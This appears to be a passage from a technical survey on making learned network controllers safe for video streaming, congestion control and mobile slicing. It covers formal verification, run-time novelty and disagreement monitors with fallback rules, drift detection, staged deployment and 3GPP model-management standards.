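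The version of Canopy trained on the delay property had a clearer benefit in everyday use. Compared with Orca, it reduced the 95th-percentile delay by 7 to 38% on links with small buffers and by 29 to 78% on links with large ones. On highly variable links with large buffers, it used 7.5% less of the capacity. Raising λ lowered delays further but reduced utilisation. Training was nearly five times slower than Orca's, but it happens only once and doesn't slow the deployed controller.

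The developers also tracked the verifier's score while training Orca in the usual way. The reward rose as expected, but the score fell. Orca was learning to increase its average reward in ways that violated the property more often, so an engineer who watched only the reward would have seen steady improvement.

Canopy produces a controller that is proved safe only in some situations. In tests of the robustness property, the verifier could fully certify 44 to 70% of Canopy's steps, compared with fewer than 5% of Orca's. Some of the uncertified steps may have been safe, because the verifier's bounds are loose. But each certificate covers only states near one that the controller reached, with only the delay allowed to vary. High certification rates on test traces therefore give no guarantee for a network whose other measurements are quite different.

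### From one decision to a whole session

A controller can satisfy a property at every decision and still behave badly over time. For example, Pensieve switched between 1,850 and 4,300 kbps on a steady link. These bitrates are two levels apart, so the limit used in diffRL's tests would allow a switch at every chunk. Each switch would lower Pensieve's own score by 2.45 points and annoy the viewer.

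Zangooei and colleagues point out that a proof about single decisions holds for any sequence of events that leads to an input in the range. The proof therefore doesn't depend on a simulator, but it describes only the next action. Operators care about results such as stalls, which depend on many actions and on how the network responds.

To check a property over k steps, whiRL joins k copies of the neural network, requires each copy's inputs to be a possible result of the previous copy's action, and searches for a run that breaks the property. It found that Aurora, on an excellent link, could keep lowering its rate until it reached the minimum and then stay there. This would leave the link almost unused, even though one small decrease would hardly matter.

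It found a similar fault in Pensieve. For every length from two to eight steps, there was a short video that Pensieve would fetch at the lowest bitrate after the first chunk, even though every chunk arrived faster than it played. Eliyahu and colleagues suspect that the heavy penalty for stalls made Pensieve too cautious. In the opposite test, with slow downloads and a nearly empty buffer, they found no run of up to eight steps in which Pensieve kept choosing bitrates above the lowest.

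Eight chunks are about half a minute of video, and longer runs soon take too much computation to check. If the worst-case work for one copy of a network with n neurons grows as 2ⁿ, then for k copies it grows as 2ᵏⁿ. Answering one question about Aurora took seconds for up to three steps and hours for seven or eight. For nine steps, there was still no answer after a day.

*Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Amir, Schapira and Katz, 2021) extended whiRL to prove properties of runs of any length. One of its techniques, k-induction, examines short sequences of k steps that may start from any state. If the verifier shows that Aurora can't go through three consecutive steps of heavy loss without lowering its rate, whatever the starting state, then this holds at every point in a connection, even one that lasts for hours. If the verifier finds a bad sequence, the result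 may be inconclusive, because the sequence may start from a state that the system could never reach. The engineer then has to try a larger k, which takes more computation.

Amir and colleagues also use invariants, conditions that are true at the start and stay true after every step. If an invariant excludes all the bad states, the controller can never reach a bad state. With these techniques, they proved properties of Aurora, Pensieve and a job scheduler that the original whiRL could not prove.

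All such proofs need a description of how the network might respond. The description used for Aurora is deliberately loose. Old measurements move back one place in the history, and new ones can take almost any value. This protects the proof against conditions missing from the training data, but it also allows sequences that no real network would produce, so some counterexamples may be false alarms. Proving a property such as "the viewer never waits more than a second" would need much stricter assumptions about capacity, and the proof would not apply whenever a real network broke them.

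### Choosing the property and the range

A proof is only as useful as the property it checks. A video controller that always picked 300 kbps would be robust and monotone, but viewers would dislike the low video quality. Zangooei and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend using such properties as safety checks for policies that already perform well. The numbers in a property can also be arbitrary. Eliyahu and colleagues defined low latency on Aurora's link as at most 1% above the minimum, and they call such choices "fairly ad hoc".

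The input range matters at least as much. Aurora's successful proofs covered the middle 70% of the range of each of its nine inputs, which is 0.7⁹, or about 4%, of all possible input combinations. Real traffic isn't spread evenly over those combinations, so the proofs may cover far more than 4% of ordinary decisions. But they exclude the most extreme conditions, which are also the most likely to be missing from training. For Pensieve, the middle 80% leaves out the lowest tenth of the buffer's range, where a bad choice is most likely to freeze the video.

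Full ranges have the opposite problem, because they include impossible inputs. In Pensieve, a chunk's throughput multiplied by its download time gives its size. If a verifier lets the two inputs vary independently, it may check a chunk that took 20 seconds to arrive at 6 Mbps. That chunk would be 120 megabits, about seven times the size of a typical four-second chunk at the top bitrate. An engineer can add constraints to exclude such cases, but verifiers handle linear constraints best, and this one involves a product. Eliyahu and colleagues avoided the difficulty by fixing one of the two inputs, which also narrowed what they could prove.

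These proofs hold for an explicit range of inputs, so a deployed controller's software can detect when a proof no longer applies by comparing each new reading with the limits of that range, which takes almost no time.

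## Detecting unfamiliar conditions in real time and switching to a fallback

Most controllers have no verified input range to check against at run time, and an input outside such a range may still lead to a good action. In 2020, Rotman and colleagues posed a more general problem, which they called online safety assurance. At each step t, a monitor must decide from the controller's training data and its history since deployment, hₜ, whether the next action, π(hₜ), is reliable. If it isn't, a simple hand-written control rule takes over as the fallback.

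Rotman argues that hand-written protocols suit the fallback role because many have run in real networks for years or decades, and their designers meant them to withstand disastrous conditions. The learned controller has to outperform the protocol only in familiar conditions, provided that the monitor detects unfamiliar ones before they do much harm.

### Three signals of uncertainty

Rotman and colleagues built three monitors for Pensieve, all with buffer-based control as the fallback. One detects novelty in recent observations. After each chunk, it computes the mean and standard deviation of the last ten throughput readings. It passes the last k of these pairs to a one-class support vector machine, a model that learns a boundary around most of the training examples and labels anything outside it an outlier. The team set k to 5 for recorded traces and 30 for synthetic ones, whose throughput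 varied more. Three outlier labels in a row trigger the fallback.

Five pairs draw on 14 readings, or about one minute of video, and thirty pairs draw on 39, or about two and a half minutes. The window therefore contains mostly old readings for a while after a sudden change. It also contains only throughput, so this monitor can't detect longer delays or unusual chunk sizes unless throughput changes too.

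Another monitor measures disagreement among policies. The team trained five copies of Pensieve that differed only in their random initial weights. In any state, each copy outputs a probability for every bitrate. The monitor discards the two copies furthest from the average and calculates

U = Σ D(πᵢ ‖ π̄)

where πᵢ is the output of remaining copy i, π̄ is the average of the three that remain, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

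The last monitor measures disagreement among value estimates, or predictions of the total reward the controller will collect from its present state. Five neural networks learn to make this prediction for a single policy, and the monitor adds up the distances of the three most central predictions from their average. Both disagreement monitors rely on the idea that networks trained on the same data should give similar answers where the data were plentiful and different answers where there were none.

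Both methods trigger the fallback when the variance of the networks' disagreement over the last five steps exceeds a threshold α for l steps in a row. This rule could miss a large but steady disagreement, because its variance is low. Networks trained on the same data can also agree on a wrong answer. For example, all five copies of a policy trained only on fast links might keep choosing a high bitrate when capacity collapses.

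The novelty detector took less than eight seconds to train, while each policy took about eight hours and each value network about four. At run time, the novelty check took about 0.5 milliseconds per decision, while measuring policy disagreement took about 3 and measuring value disagreement about 4. These delays are trivial for video, but 3 or 4 milliseconds would be a large part of the 10 milliseconds Sage has for each decision.

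### Pensieve on mismatched data

The experiment used six datasets. Two contained recordings from mobile networks, 3G in Norway and 4G in Belgium. The other four were synthetic, with throughput values drawn independently from a gamma distribution in two datasets, a logistic distribution in one and an exponential distribution in one. The team trained Pensieve separately on each dataset and tested each trained version on all six, which gave 6 matched pairs and 30 mismatched ones.

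Pensieve beat buffer-based control on all six datasets when it was trained and tested on the same one. When the training and test datasets differed, it usually lost, and sometimes did worse than choosing each bitrate at random. The Belgian-trained version that failed on Norwegian traces also did worse than random choice on two of the synthetic datasets.

To compare the monitors fairly, Rotman and colleagues chose α and l so that all three gave the same QoE on matched data. Otherwise, a monitor could look safe by constantly switching to the fallback. They scaled the scores on mismatched data so that random choice scored 0 and buffer-based control scored 1.

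All three monitors improved Pensieve's worst, average and median scores. Novelty detection had the highest worst-case and average scores, while value disagreement had the highest single score. Policy disagreement had a slightly higher median than the other two, but its average was below that of random choice, so a few of its failures must have been very large.

Rotman and colleagues suggest that policy disagreement did worst because several different policies can be equally good. One copy might lower the bitrate as soon as throughput falls, while another waits until the buffer shrinks. The copies then disagree even in familiar conditions, so the threshold has to be high to avoid constant switching. But a high threshold also allows disagreement in unfamiliar conditions, where that disagreement should trigger the fallback. The value networks avoid this problem because they all assess the same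 policy. This explanation is plausible, but the team presents it as a conjecture.

The monitors also sometimes switched when they didn't need to. As a result, the protected versions scored below unprotected Pensieve on all six matched pairs, though still above buffer-based control. Whether a monitor improves QoE overall depends on how often conditions are unfamiliar. If false switches lower QoE by an average of 5 points in familiar sessions and correct switches raise it by 45 points in unfamiliar ones, the monitor improves average QoE once more than 10% of sessions are unfamiliar.

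The experiment was a fairly easy test for novelty detection. The datasets differed in throughput, which is what the detector observes, and only 2 of the 30 mismatched pairs consisted of two real datasets. Conditions were also unfamiliar from the first chunk, so the results don't show how quickly a monitor would react to a change mid-session.

### Setting the threshold

Suppose a novelty detector raises a false alarm on 5% of decisions in familiar conditions. A player that fetches one 4-second segment every 4 seconds makes 900 decisions an hour, so switching to the fallback at every alarm would cause about 45 false switches an hour. If the rule requires three alarms in a row and the errors are independent, the chance of a false switch at any given decision is 0.05³ = 0.000125, or about 0.1 false switches an hour. However, the player then can't switch until three segments have arrived under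 the new conditions, which takes at least 12 seconds.

In practice, the errors are correlated because consecutive windows of 14 readings share 13 of them, so one odd reading can affect 14 decisions in a row. Suppose that 5% of decisions still raise a false alarm, but each false alarm has an 80% chance of being followed immediately by another. Of the 45 false alarms in an hour, 9 start a new run, and 0.8² = 64% of those runs reach three false alarms in a row. The player would then switch falsely 5.8 times an hour, more than fifty times the rate calculated for independent errors.

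The table shows how both rates depend on the number of alarms required. The last column uses the earlier example of a player with 6 seconds of video buffered on a link that has dropped to 1 Mbps. It assumes that from then on the detector raises an alarm at every decision and the policy keeps choosing 2.85 Mbps.

| Alarms required | False switches per hour, independent errors | False switches per hour, correlated errors | Frozen picture before the fallback's first choice |
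|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42.8 | 9.0 | 0 s |
| 2 | 2.1 | 7.2 | 5.4 s |
| 3 | 0.1 | 5.8 | 12.8 s |

With correlated errors, requiring each extra alarm removes only 20% of the false switches but still increases the harm from a real change. The delay is also longer than 12 seconds in this example. The player makes a decision only when a segment arrives, and each segment now takes 11.4 seconds, so the monitor reacts most slowly when the link is worst.

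The correlation between false alarms can be even stronger. If they all came from the 5% of viewers with unusual but harmless connections, only those viewers would get the fallback, and they would get it for nearly the whole session. Engineers should therefore count false switches over complete recorded sessions instead of multiplying error rates for single decisions.

Some more elaborate detectors also fail on real workloads. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Time-Varying Systems*, Hamadanian, Schwarzkopf and colleagues (2022) tested a general method that learns how a system normally responds and reports a change when the responses no longer match. On request traces from a production web service, the method failed both when the workload changed smoothly and when it changed often and abruptly. With its default settings, it kept detecting new environments and launched hundreds of models.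 A simpler detector based on two features the researchers had chosen, job arrival rate and job size, worked much better.

### Unfamiliar conditions that do no harm

Even a perfect novelty detector would raise some useless alarms, because a controller may cope well with conditions it has never seen. Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, trained a small neural network on a standard control problem, keeping a pole upright on a moving cart, and then changed the gravity and the pole's length and mass. In many of the altered settings, the pole stayed up even though the motions were very unlike those in training. Similarly, in networking, Aurora worked well on links much faster than any in its training. A novelty detector might have replaced it with Cubic for no benefit.

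Missing unfamiliar conditions is more dangerous than raising a false alarm. In *C3*, an early version of the work on Canopy, Yang, Saxena and colleagues (2024) describe failures of Orca on inputs that were not strikingly new. When its delay readings contained small errors, Orca kept its congestion window small although delays were low, but it chose a larger window in a similar state without the errors. On another trace, with no added errors, Cubic proposed a window of more than 100 packets to fill the link, and Orca's learned component repeatedly cut it to fewer than 50. Yang and colleagues attribute such failures to states that Orca had not explored in training, but a novelty detector would need to be very sensitive to distinguish these states from similar, harmless ones.

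Orca also shows that a hand-written rule inside a controller is not automatically a fallback. Orca multiplies Cubic's window by 2²ᵃ, where a is the learned component's output, between −1 and 1. The learned component can shrink the window to a quarter of the size Cubic sets or expand it to four times that size, and nothing in the design removes this influence when the component's outputs are poor.

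*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) separates three situations that call for different responses. Conditions may lie outside the domain for which engineers designed the system, as when a car built for Europe encounters a Chinese road sign. They may lie inside that domain but be too rare in the training data. Or the data may cover them well, but the model has still learned them badly. A novelty detector can catch the first two but would not be expected to flag badly learned conditions, which may include the steady 3,000 kbps link on which Pensieve underused the best bitrate. Rotman and colleagues point out that disagreement among policies or value estimates could in principle reveal such weaknesses.

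### Predicting a violation directly

Lin and colleagues propose a monitor that tracks safety directly by predicting the system's next few states and calculating the smallest margin by which those states satisfy a safety requirement. For a video player, the margin could be the lowest buffer level over the next five segments. The monitor raises an alarm when the predicted margin is smaller than an allowance C for prediction errors.

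Adaptive conformal prediction sets this allowance from the monitor's recent errors. At step t, Cₜ is the level that a share δₜ of past errors exceeded, counting only errors in the optimistic direction. The share then changes according to

δₜ₊₁ = δₜ + γ(δ − eₜ)

where δ is the target rate of misses, γ controls the speed of adjustment, and eₜ is 1 if the latest error exceeded the allowance and 0 if it didn't. Lin and colleagues used δ = 0.1 and γ = 0.005. A miss lowers δₜ by 0.0045, which makes the monitor more cautious, and a success raises it by 0.0005. Nine successes offset one miss, so the rate of misses settles at 10%.

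Suppose a video monitor predicts that the buffer will not fall below 5 seconds. With an allowance of 3 seconds for prediction error, it raises no alarm. If the network then changes and the predictions become too optimistic, the allowance grows. Once it exceeds 5 seconds, the same prediction triggers an alarm, without the monitor ever checking whether conditions are familiar.

The method has a guarantee that holds for any distribution shift. After T steps,

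|share of misses − δ| ≤ (max(δ₁, 1 − δ₁) + γ) / (Tγ)

With the settings above and δ₁ = 0.1, the right-hand side is 181/T. For a player that makes 900 decisions an hour, this guarantees only that the miss rate after the first hour is within 20 percentage points of the target. Narrowing the margin to one point takes about 20 hours of viewing. A congestion controller that decides every 10 milliseconds would need about three minutes. The guarantee covers only the average, so the misses could all come in the minutes after a sudden change, when an operator most needs the alarm.

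Lin and colleagues tested the monitor on simulated cars, not networks. In one test, a car's laser sensor lost five of its 21 beams. Predictions without any allowance caught 48% of the coming violations, and the adaptive allowance raised this only to 56%. After the team also trained new predictors on the situations the monitor had predicted badly, it caught 94% and gave nearly five steps of warning, the most possible. But the share of alarms that were correct fell from 100% to 76%.

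The monitor reached 94% after it had already learned from the new conditions, so 56% is the better guide to how it would perform on a first encounter. It also had the exact positions of the car and every obstacle. The same kind of prediction is much harder in a network, because a video player or a sender can't directly observe other people's traffic.

### Recent monitors for network controllers

Several recent network monitors also check the proposed action instead of whether conditions are unfamiliar. *SafeLink-Agent* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds an "auditor" to three learned video controllers and tests them on traces from Starlink, a satellite internet service whose capacity can drop as satellites move. The controller requests a bitrate, and the auditor lowers it if it is risky given the buffer level and a cautious estimate of capacity. The adaptive version becomes stricter when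 the buffer is low or the link looks dangerous. A language model proposes the auditor's settings, and the system accepts them only if they work on replayed traces.

The researchers call a session severe if the picture freezes for more than 10 seconds in total. The adaptive auditor made severe sessions much rarer:

| Controller | Severe sessions without auditor | Severe sessions with auditor | Decisions overridden | Change in QoE |
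|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pensieve | 44.5% | 10.1% | 21.9% | +2.5% |
| SABR | 38.5% | 11.0% | 12.5% | −2.3% |
| Comyco | 34.1% | 8.2% | 9.6% | −3.1% |

For Pensieve, shorter stalls more than made up for the lower bitrates. In one difficult session with another learned controller, the auditor changed a third of the requests and cut total stall time from 44.9 seconds to 4.2.

These results show that correcting individual requests can prevent most long stalls without replacing the policy, but they don't show that the policy was worth keeping. On 192 traces with especially low minimum throughput, the hand-written RobustMPC had 13 severe sessions (6.8%), a lower rate than any of the audited controllers. The comparison is rough because the audited controllers ran on a different set of sessions, but an operator should still test the fallback alone on the same traces before deploying a learned policy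 with an auditor.

Run-time checks matter in mobile networks partly because proofs are scarce. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for 6G AI-RAN* (2026), a survey, finds that direct verification of neural control applications is less developed than verification of simplified models of their behaviour. *SafeSlice* (2025) describes a slicing controller with a second model that predicts the latency an allocation would cause. If it predicts a breach of the latency limit, the system overrides the allocation. In tests with changed traffic, the system kept long-term latency within the limit but used more radio resources than a controller without the constraint.

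The latency predictor is also a learned model, with a typical error of 4.4 on a scale of 0 to 50, so an allocation predicted to fall just under the limit could easily exceed it. A shift in traffic could make the errors larger. *FAROS* (2026) uses forecasts to estimate the risk of slicing decisions, but leaves recalibrating those estimates under substantial distribution shift to future work.

Other designs check for specific warning signs. The run-time rules of Hè and colleagues correct an action only when a known failure pattern recurs, and Agua's concepts could give engineers a readable signal. In *How I learned to stop worrying and love learned OS policies*, Saxena, Chen and colleagues (2025) propose a common format for such checks in operating systems, where congestion control usually runs. An engineer specifies a property of the model's inputs, its outputs or the system's behaviour, and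 an action to take if the property fails.

One example is a model that predicts whether a storage device will respond slowly. Once a second, a monitor checks how often the model has wrongly sent requests to a slow device, and it disables the model if the rate exceeds 5%. Average delay fell after the monitor disabled the model. A monitor that checks results can also catch failures in familiar conditions, but it can act only after some harm has occurred.

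### Handing control back

Rotman and colleagues specify when to switch to buffer-based control but not when to switch back. If the fallback keeps control for the rest of the session, a single unnecessary switch loses any further benefit from the learned policy. If the learned policy regains control as soon as the alarm stops, the two controllers may alternate. The learned policy might drain the buffer until the monitor intervenes, regain control once the fallback has refilled it, and drain it again.

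To prevent rapid switching between a learned policy and its fallback, designers often set a stricter condition for returning control than for taking it away. Hamadanian and colleagues applied this to a program that sends a duplicate of any slow request to a second server. Duplicates can reduce delays but also add load, and without a safeguard, delays could grow without limit while the policy was learning. Their safeguard stops all duplicates when any server's queue exceeds 50 requests and returns control to the policy only when every queue is below 3. The low threshold for returning control also lets the policy restart with an almost empty system.

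*ReForge* includes settings for the same purpose in its video controller, which chooses among several hand-written rules. Conditions can block a rule wherever it would be dangerous. Other settings specify a minimum number of chunks between switches, a margin to discourage switches for small gains, and a default rule for the start of a session. An engineer could use similar settings to control switches between a learned policy and its fallback.

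The choice of signal affects how safely the system can return control to the learned policy. While the fallback runs, a novelty detector can keep checking throughput, and the value networks can keep assessing states. Monitoring only for stalls provides little information during this time, because the fallback may be preventing them. The system could instead return control in stages. For video, Hamadanian and colleagues let a policy that was still learning make decisions only for chunks where a mistake could do little harm, while buffer-based control handled the rest. They then gradually gave the policy riskier decisions. The same procedure could test a policy after an alarm.

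Separate monitors can also interfere with each other. Saxena and colleagues warn that correcting one violation may cause another, making the system oscillate between the two. In a mobile network, for example, one application might reduce a slice's delay by giving it more capacity, which could push a neighbouring slice over its own limit and trigger a second monitor. An operator would need to test the monitors together, since each could pass its own tests and still interfere with the others.

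### When the fallback fails too

A fallback can sometimes fail, as long as it does better than the learned controller in the state where it takes over. Buffer-based control did better than the learned controller on most, but not all, of Rotman and colleagues' mismatched pairs of training and test conditions. Hand-written rules also perform worse in some conditions. In Xie and colleagues' tests of RobustMPC, 1.9% of ordinary sessions were severe, compared with 4.2% of sessions with the most frequent satellite changes.

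Operators can reduce this risk by choosing a more cautious fallback than they would want for everyday use. A conservative setting of BOLA reduced severe sessions from 0.63% to 0.23% but lowered QoE by 7.8% when it ran all the time. As a fallback, it would lower QoE only after an alarm. The fallback also has to start from the state in which the learned controller leaves the session. If the buffer is already empty, even the lowest bitrate may not prevent a stall, so switching earlier can help more than using a better fallback rule.

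Sometimes no fallback rule can meet the requirement. A link may be too slow for even the lowest bitrate, or the combined demand in a slicing system may exceed the available capacity. Saxena and colleagues suggest reducing the load in such cases by giving low-priority tasks fewer resources or stopping them. They call this drastic and reserve it for situations where a fallback isn't feasible. A mobile operator would have to decide in advance which slice loses capacity first, because a monitor that must act within a fraction of a second leaves no time for a human decision.

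## Monitoring a deployed controller over months

A run-time monitor like Rotman and colleagues' checks for a sudden unfamiliar condition, such as a link that collapses in the middle of a session. Drift is a gradual loss of performance as traffic, equipment or users change, and it can happen without any unusual sessions. If a streaming service gains a few more viewers on slow connections every week, each day looks like the one before, but after a year the controller may serve an audience very different from the one in its training data.

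### Why a falling reward is ambiguous

Suppose a video controller averages a QoE of 1.20 in spring and 0.90 in autumn. The reward alone doesn't show whether the controller has drifted or the network has become harder for every controller.

If a learned controller's reward falls from 1.20 to 0.90 over several months, either network conditions have become harder or the controller has become less suited to them. An operator can tell which by leaving a small random share of sessions on the old hand-written rule. If the rule's reward fell from 1.00 to 0.70 over the same months, the learned controller is still 0.20 ahead, and retraining would probably help little. If the rule's reward stayed at 1.00, the learned controller has gone from 0.20 ahead to 0.10 behind. A steady or rising reward needs the same check, because easier conditions can hide a controller's decline.

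This comparison takes time. A service the size of Puffer in early 2020 that left 5% of its traffic on the old rule would collect about 3 stream-days of comparison data each day, or one stream-year every four months.

Slow changes also call for a detector that adds up small losses. One classical method, the cumulative sum or CUSUM, calculates

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − k)

and raises an alarm when Sₜ exceeds a limit h. Here xₜ could be how much of its original advantage the controller has lost by week t, and k is a loss small enough to ignore. Suppose the advantage shrinks by 0.01 a week, with k = 0.02 and h = 0.10. The alarm comes in week 7, whereas a rule that waits for a single weekly loss above 0.10 would take until week 11. But if the operator measured each week's loss against the previous week instead of against the launch, xₜ would always be 0.01 and the alarm would never come.

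### A drift index for slicing agents

Ameur, Brik and Ksentini (2026), in *Uncertainty-aware zero-touch drift management for trustworthy DRL in 5G/6G networks*, developed a detector specifically for reinforcement-learning agents in telecoms. The team, based at the research institute EURECOM and the University of Sharjah, uses "drift" for sudden losses of performance as well as slow ones. Its index combines three signals:

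D = ⅓ D_KPI + ⅓ D_SA + ⅓ I × D_U

D_KPI measures how far network measurements such as throughput and delay have moved from a reference period, allowing for how much they normally vary together. D_SA compares how often each state-action pair occurs now with how often it occurred in the reference period. D_U is the change in the agent's uncertainty. The switch I is 1 at regular intervals and whenever D_KPI or D_SA passes its threshold, and 0 otherwise. This limits how often D_U counts.

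To estimate uncertainty, the agent's neural network outputs an amount of evidence for each action as well as a preference. Uncertainty is the number of actions divided by the total evidence, so with three actions, total evidence of 30 gives an uncertainty of 0.1 and 4 gives 0.75. This method needs only one network, while the disagreement monitors for Pensieve needed five.

The slicing agents in the experiments chose continuous amounts of capacity, so they used a different formula, the expected variance of the predicted quantity. This variance can rise when traffic becomes noisier, even if the agent has seen such traffic before. Despite the signal's name, a rise therefore does not necessarily mean that conditions are unfamiliar.

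When D passes its threshold, a rule-based policy takes over and the system retrains the agent on a mixture of old and recent data. The retrained agent then returns to service without human intervention. Ameur and colleagues tested only the detection step.

They simulated a network that divided capacity among urgent traffic, large numbers of connected devices and mobile broadband. Three agents, each trained with a different algorithm, ran until the team introduced one sudden and lasting change. The index had been low and stable, and it rose sharply for all three. The team also compared it with detectors adapted from other fields:

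| Detector | Accuracy | Precision (share of alarms that were correct) | Recall (share of drift caught) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composite index | 0.906 | 0.886 | 0.926 |
| Out-of-distribution detection | 0.812 | 0.762 | 0.832 |
| Environment monitoring | 0.722 | 0.792 | 0.632 |
| Reward monitoring | 0.698 | 0.568 | 0.868 |

The reward monitor detected most of the drift, but 43% of its alarms were false, as one would expect from an ambiguous signal.

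Ameur and colleagues don't quantify the detection delay, saying only that the index crossed its threshold "shortly after" the change. They don't give a false-alarm rate either, but we can estimate one from the table. If the index's three figures describe a single set of samples, about half the samples came from the drift period, and about 11% of the rest raised an alarm. This estimate is rough because the other detectors' figures imply somewhat different proportions of drift samples.

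A false-alarm rate of 11% would be a serious problem in service, where drift is much rarer than in the test. If 1% of samples came from periods of drift and the error rates stayed the same, about 92% of alarms would be false. An operator would have to wait for many alarms in a row before retraining anything.

The experiment also provides little evidence about slow drift. Whenever the index stays below its threshold, the system updates its reference with current data. This keeps harmless changes from building up into false alarms, but, as with comparing each week to the one before, a gradual change could shift the reference and never trigger an alarm. A second reference, fixed at launch, would be a simple safeguard.

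### Deciding whether drift warrants retraining

*Detecting Model Drifts in Non-Stationary Environment Using Edit Operation Measures* (2025) compares the sequences of states that an agent visits, so it also works where nobody can measure the reward. Agua's concept tracking can show a similar change in a form that is easier for an engineer to read. But a change in the pattern of states or the mix of concepts doesn't show that the controller now performs worse.

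*Foundation Model-Driven Agentic AI for 6G* (2026) proposes testing whether an agent's live inputs and outputs still match a reference from training, and raising an alarm only if a statistically significant difference persists. A busy network produces so much data that the test can flag differences too small to matter. The paper leaves the choice of test, threshold and window length for production use to a later deployment study.

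*Towards Reliable AI in 6G* (2025) describes two detectors that trigger retraining based on its expected benefit, which they calculate without labelled data from after deployment. On two real wireless tasks, locating devices and finding faulty links, they triggered retraining with F1 scores of 0.94 and 1.00 and reduced false-alarm rates by up to 20 percentage points. However, the detectors monitored predictive models, and a controller is harder to judge because its actions change the data it later receives.

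*ADORN* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to decide when to retrain a predictive model in an open radio access network. Its agent observes the mean and variance of recent traffic and chooses whether to retrain. The reward depends on how far the model's error exceeds a set threshold, and it penalises needless retraining. This adds a learned controller on top of the predictive model, but the controller has only two coarse inputs and two actions, so an engineer could print out its whole policy.

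Comparing sites also helps. In *BeGREEN Intelligent Plane for AI-driven Energy Efficient O-RAN management* (2026), applications at several radio controllers can report on the same model, and a central application uses the reports to trigger retraining. If only one site reports a decline, engineers should probably look for a local fault first.

### Entering service in stages

Operators can detect drift much more easily if they have recorded how the controller behaved when it was new, and a staged introduction provides that record.

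In shadow operation, the learned controller receives live measurements and logs the actions it would take, while the old controller still runs the network. Engineers can check the log for absurd choices, missed deadlines and unfamiliar inputs at no risk to users. They can't see what the logged actions would have led to, because every state still results from the old controller's actions. A learned controller that would slowly drain a video buffer could look fine in a shadow test, since the old controller would keep refilling the buffer.

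Engineers can use an old controller's logs to estimate how a new policy would perform, provided the old controller sometimes acted at random and recorded the probability of each action. If it chose an action with probability 0.1 and the new policy would choose it with probability 0.4, engineers count that outcome four times. This method doesn't work if the old controller always made the same choice in the same state, because its logs contain no outcomes for the alternatives.

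The next stage is a limited trial against the old controller. A video service can randomly assign sessions to either controller, but a Wi-Fi channel plan affects everyone in a building. For Wi-Fi, engineers can instead run a switchback experiment, in which the two controllers take turns on the same network. If the new controller does better, the operator extends it to more sites and keeps the old one ready to take over.

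Companies outside networking use similar practices. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists shadow tests, switchback experiments, monitoring and a retraining schedule as parts of production use. It also finds that companies limit learning to narrow tasks. In Meta's bidding system, reinforcement learning tunes the parameters of an existing controller, and the neural networks used for tuning are never deployed. The survey names DiDi's ride dispatch and DeepMind's cooling controller as deployments with documented guardrails, fallbacks and measurements. These deployments are good evidence that learning can improve one well-measured part of a system, but not that it can safely replace the whole system.

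DeepMind's data-centre cooling system is a clear example of handing over control gradually. The first version only made recommendations to human operators. A later version acted by itself, with rule-based control as a backup, and operators could take over at any time.

### Huawei's Wi-Fi deployment

Every ten minutes, Huawei's controller chooses the radio channel of every access point in a building or campus and whether to combine channels for more speed. *The long and winding road to Deep Autonomous Networks*, by Iacoboaiea, Krolikowski and colleagues, describes a deployment with 34 access points and about a thousand devices a day. Their later paper, *From Design to Deployment of Zero-touch Deep Reinforcement Learning WLANs*, reports on the Nanjing campus, with 30 access points and several thousand devices.

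The first safeguard was to train only in simulation. Training required more than a million interactions and took about eight hours on a graphics processor. A million interactions would have taken 19 years on a real network, at one every ten minutes. Old logs could not replace the simulator because the previous system changed its settings only once a day and had tried few of the possible configurations.

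The team made the simulator more accurate by adjusting the signal strength at which two access points count as neighbours until simulated interference best matched interference measured in the real network. The resulting threshold was −82 dBm.

It then tested the trained policy with wrong signal readings. When all readings were 8 decibels too low, regret rose by 22%, compared with 2% when they were 8 decibels too high. Low readings make the controller overlook interference between neighbours. In later monitoring, a gradual fall in reported signal strength would therefore warrant a more sensitive alarm than a rise.

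On the live networks, the learned controller alternated week by week with the old system, which optimised a plan once a day from forecasts. Traffic differed from week to week, so the team also compared periods with the same average load. The learned controller reduced the load on the busiest access points, measured at the 95th percentile, and raised the median. It moved traffic from crowded access points to quieter ones, as intended.

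The result is encouraging, but it doesn't isolate the benefit of learning. One system adjusted the network 144 times a day and the other once, so a simple hand-written rule that ran every ten minutes might have produced much of the same improvement. The team plotted the differences without stating their size or uncertainty. It also measured how busy the channels were, not how fast or reliable users found the network.

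Besides keeping the legacy system in reserve, Iacoboaiea and colleagues suggest that a controller can start by proposing changes, with explanations, for an operator to approve. They do not describe an automatic drift alarm or a rule for when to retrain. The months of tests show that the controller could run on real networks, but they do not show how anyone would notice if its performance began to decline.

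### What 3GPP and O-RAN documents provide

3GPP, the body that standardises mobile networks, has an adopted specification on managing machine-learning models. The European standards institute ETSI publishes it as ETSI's *TS 128 105* (2025). In such documents, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. The most relevant provisions are:

| Capability of the management system | Wording |
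|---|---|
| The operator can set performance thresholds that trigger retraining | Shall |
| The system reports a version number for each retrained model | Shall |
| The operator can request a test of a model and receive the results | Shall |
| The operator can obtain a performance evaluation of a model in use | Shall |
| The operator can identify models that may be degrading the network | Should |
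| The operator can switch a model on and off | Should |
| The operator can limit the settings a reinforcement-learning agent may explore | Should |
| The system can report explanations of a model's outputs | Should |

Even the firm requirements cover only what the management system must make possible. The specification doesn't set threshold values, and it doesn't require an operator to choose a sensible threshold or to act when a model crosses it.

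According to the specification, if a model performs badly in a live network, the operator could return to an earlier model or run the network without machine learning, in both cases without interrupting service. For reinforcement learning, the text calls for a set of fallback actions, such as switching to a conventional method or ending the process, in case the agent behaves unexpectedly. But the accompanying formal requirements for reinforcement learning include no fallback action, and all of them are worded with "should".

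The document describes learning directly on a live network, but current specifications do not support it. An agent that learns from recorded data can go through testing and an optional emulation step before deployment. The specification lists test measures such as accuracy and mean squared error, which suit models whose outputs can be checked against correct answers. These are less useful for a slicing policy, although the list allows other measures.

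Ameur and colleagues argue that 3GPP and ETSI standards largely overlook drift in reinforcement-learning agents. Their criticism is partly fair. The specification covers declining performance and retraining in general, but its thresholds apply to performance measurements, so an operator who relied on them alone could not be sure what a falling reward meant.

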